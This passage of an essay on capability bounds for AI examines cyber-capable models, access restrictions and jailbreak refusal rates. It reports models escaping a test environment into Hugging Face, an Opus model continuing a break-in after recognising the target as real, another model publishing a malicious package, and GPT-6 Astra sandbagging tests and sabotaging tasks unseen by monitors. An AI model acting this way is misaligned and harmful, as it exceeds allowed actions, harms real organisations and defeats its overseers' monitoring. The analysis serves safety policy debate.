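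By contrast, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons was similar to that of earlier models, and that the risk from new ones would remain low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. These judgements don't measure ability directly, because risk also depends on obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory. But they suggest that general progress in coding and reasoning doesn't raise every dangerous ability equally fast. Hacking is so close to programming that separating them may be impossible, while making a pathogen also takes physical work and specialised facts of the kind that a filter can remove.

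### Limiting who can use the ability

OpenAI had the same problem in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In one test, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

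OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. *Path to Astra* doesn't discuss training a weaker model instead. It does describe helping defenders find and fix flaws as a central part of OpenAI's safety approach, and a model that couldn't find flaws couldn't do that. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, and that the first testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. If hacking ability does come with coding skill, a model that was worse at hacking would also have been worse at programming, and so less useful to everyone else.

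The rest of the public got the model under restrictions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ordinary paying customers would have access within days. For them, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added classifiers that look for misuse, and set a stricter limit for accounts that seem risky. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and monitoring might catch some of the 8.5% it did not refuse, but they also sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

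Anthropic does something similar for Mythos Preview and later models. It monitors cyber requests and sorts them by how likely they are to be legitimate. Writing a computer worm is nearly always harmful, developing an exploit is sometimes legitimate, and looking for vulnerabilities is usually legitimate. In October 2026 the company introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, so that vetted users are blocked less often. Anthropic expects the same problem to arise in other fields where better AI helps both attackers and defenders.

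Restricting access limits what a given user can elicit from the model, but it doesn't separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, and both stay in the parameters. Anyone who gets past the refusals or steals the parameters can use the model's full ability. If the model's capability were truly bounded, a thief would get only a weak model.

Access rules also don't prevent harm that the model causes without a malicious user. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger, one that exists during development, before there are any customers to vet. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

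OpenAI addresses this danger by training the model to respect restrictions and by monitoring its written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra respected limits far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, when told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes sabotage a task unnoticed. These safeguards matter more as the model becomes more capable, because there is no limit on its ability to fall back on if they fail.

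### Safety research and break-ins at similar levels

Using AI for research on making later systems safe matters especially for the argument over capability bounds. If a model could do that research while still too weak to cause much harm, a developer could stop at that level of capability and use the model to prepare for stronger ones. Two findings from the summer of 2026 come from neighbouring models, so they can be roughly compared.

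Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August that agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had mitigated ten target alignment failures, cases where a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. Safety researchers hope for useful work of this kind.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

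Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. It couldn't reach its simulated target and found a real company with the same name online. It then extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it continued. A newer model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, after concluding again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had successfully contacted by then had noticed the break-in.

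If Opus 4.8 is at least as capable as Opus 4.7, then by the time Anthropic's models could do this safety work, they could also break into poorly protected organisations. A developer who wanted Opus 4.8's help with alignment would have had to accept that it could also do some harm.

These two findings give only upper bounds, so they don't establish that the gap is narrow. The first shows that u, for this kind of research, is no higher than the level of Opus 4.8, and the second shows that d, for this kind of break-in, is no higher than the level of Opus 4.7. Both thresholds could be much lower, and either could be the lower one. A model from a year earlier might have mitigated half of the ten failures, or might have guessed a weak password just as well.

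The harm also required far less than dangerous generality. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. They attacked because attacking was their task in the exercise, and they ran without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion is convenient for the company, but it is consistent with most of what the company describes. The incidents do show that a model well below the "Critical" level can break into a real organisation.

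To measure the gap, researchers could give a series of models from one developer the same safety research problems and the same simulated attacks, with equally good tools. They would look for models that do well on the research and badly on the attacks. The Firefox results are a small version of this test, and Opus 4.6 would fit that pattern. But such a result would apply only to the tasks tested.

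### What a developer loses by stopping alone

If a developer finds a level of capability that is safe and useful and stays there while its rivals go further, it will first lose sales. A bank that wants the best tool for finding flaws in its software will buy from another company, and so will programmers who want the best coding assistant.

The cautious developer also does its own research more slowly. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks this speeds up its overall progress by a factor of less than two, because computing power still limits how quickly it can pursue new ideas. If the true factor is 1.5, a rival using such a model would make as much progress in a year as the cautious developer would make in 18 months without AI. The real difference would be smaller,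 since the cautious developer could still use its own weaker models.

In return, the world gets a delay, which may be short. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level. OpenAI also reported a perfect score on the same set of browser exploits, but it suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it made a newer set. If Anthropic had stopped at Opus 4.6, someone else would probably have had a comparable model before the end of the year.

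Those months can still matter, and they are part of Anthropic's case for building the stronger model and restricting it. Eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others had a chance to repair their software before attackers could get a similar tool. With a weaker model, they would have found fewer flaws and might have been unprepared for the first strong attacker. This argument supports going ahead only if the restrictions hold and the announcement doesn't encourage rivals to hurry. Any leading developer could also make the same argument for its next model.

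Drexler is more optimistic about competition. He thinks that self-transforming agents would offer little that a collection of services couldn't, so developers would have little reason to build them. He also expects people to keep making strategic decisions themselves. The need for speed can force a company or an army to hand tactical decisions to AI systems, but in strategy the quality of a decision matters more, and a system able to make excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options for people to choose from. If he is right, a developer who refuses to build the most dangerous kind of agent would lose very little.

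That may be right about those agents, but it doesn't help with a model that is dangerous because it programs so well. The cost of a bound depends on whether it removes something customers want. Few people would stop using a chatbot because it knows nothing about making viruses more contagious, so a company can filter out that knowledge without losing many sales. A cap low enough to prevent Mythos Preview's exploits would also have limited its coding, which is one of the main things Anthropic sells. Such a limit would cost a company much less if its rivals had to obey it too, as they would under a compute treaty.
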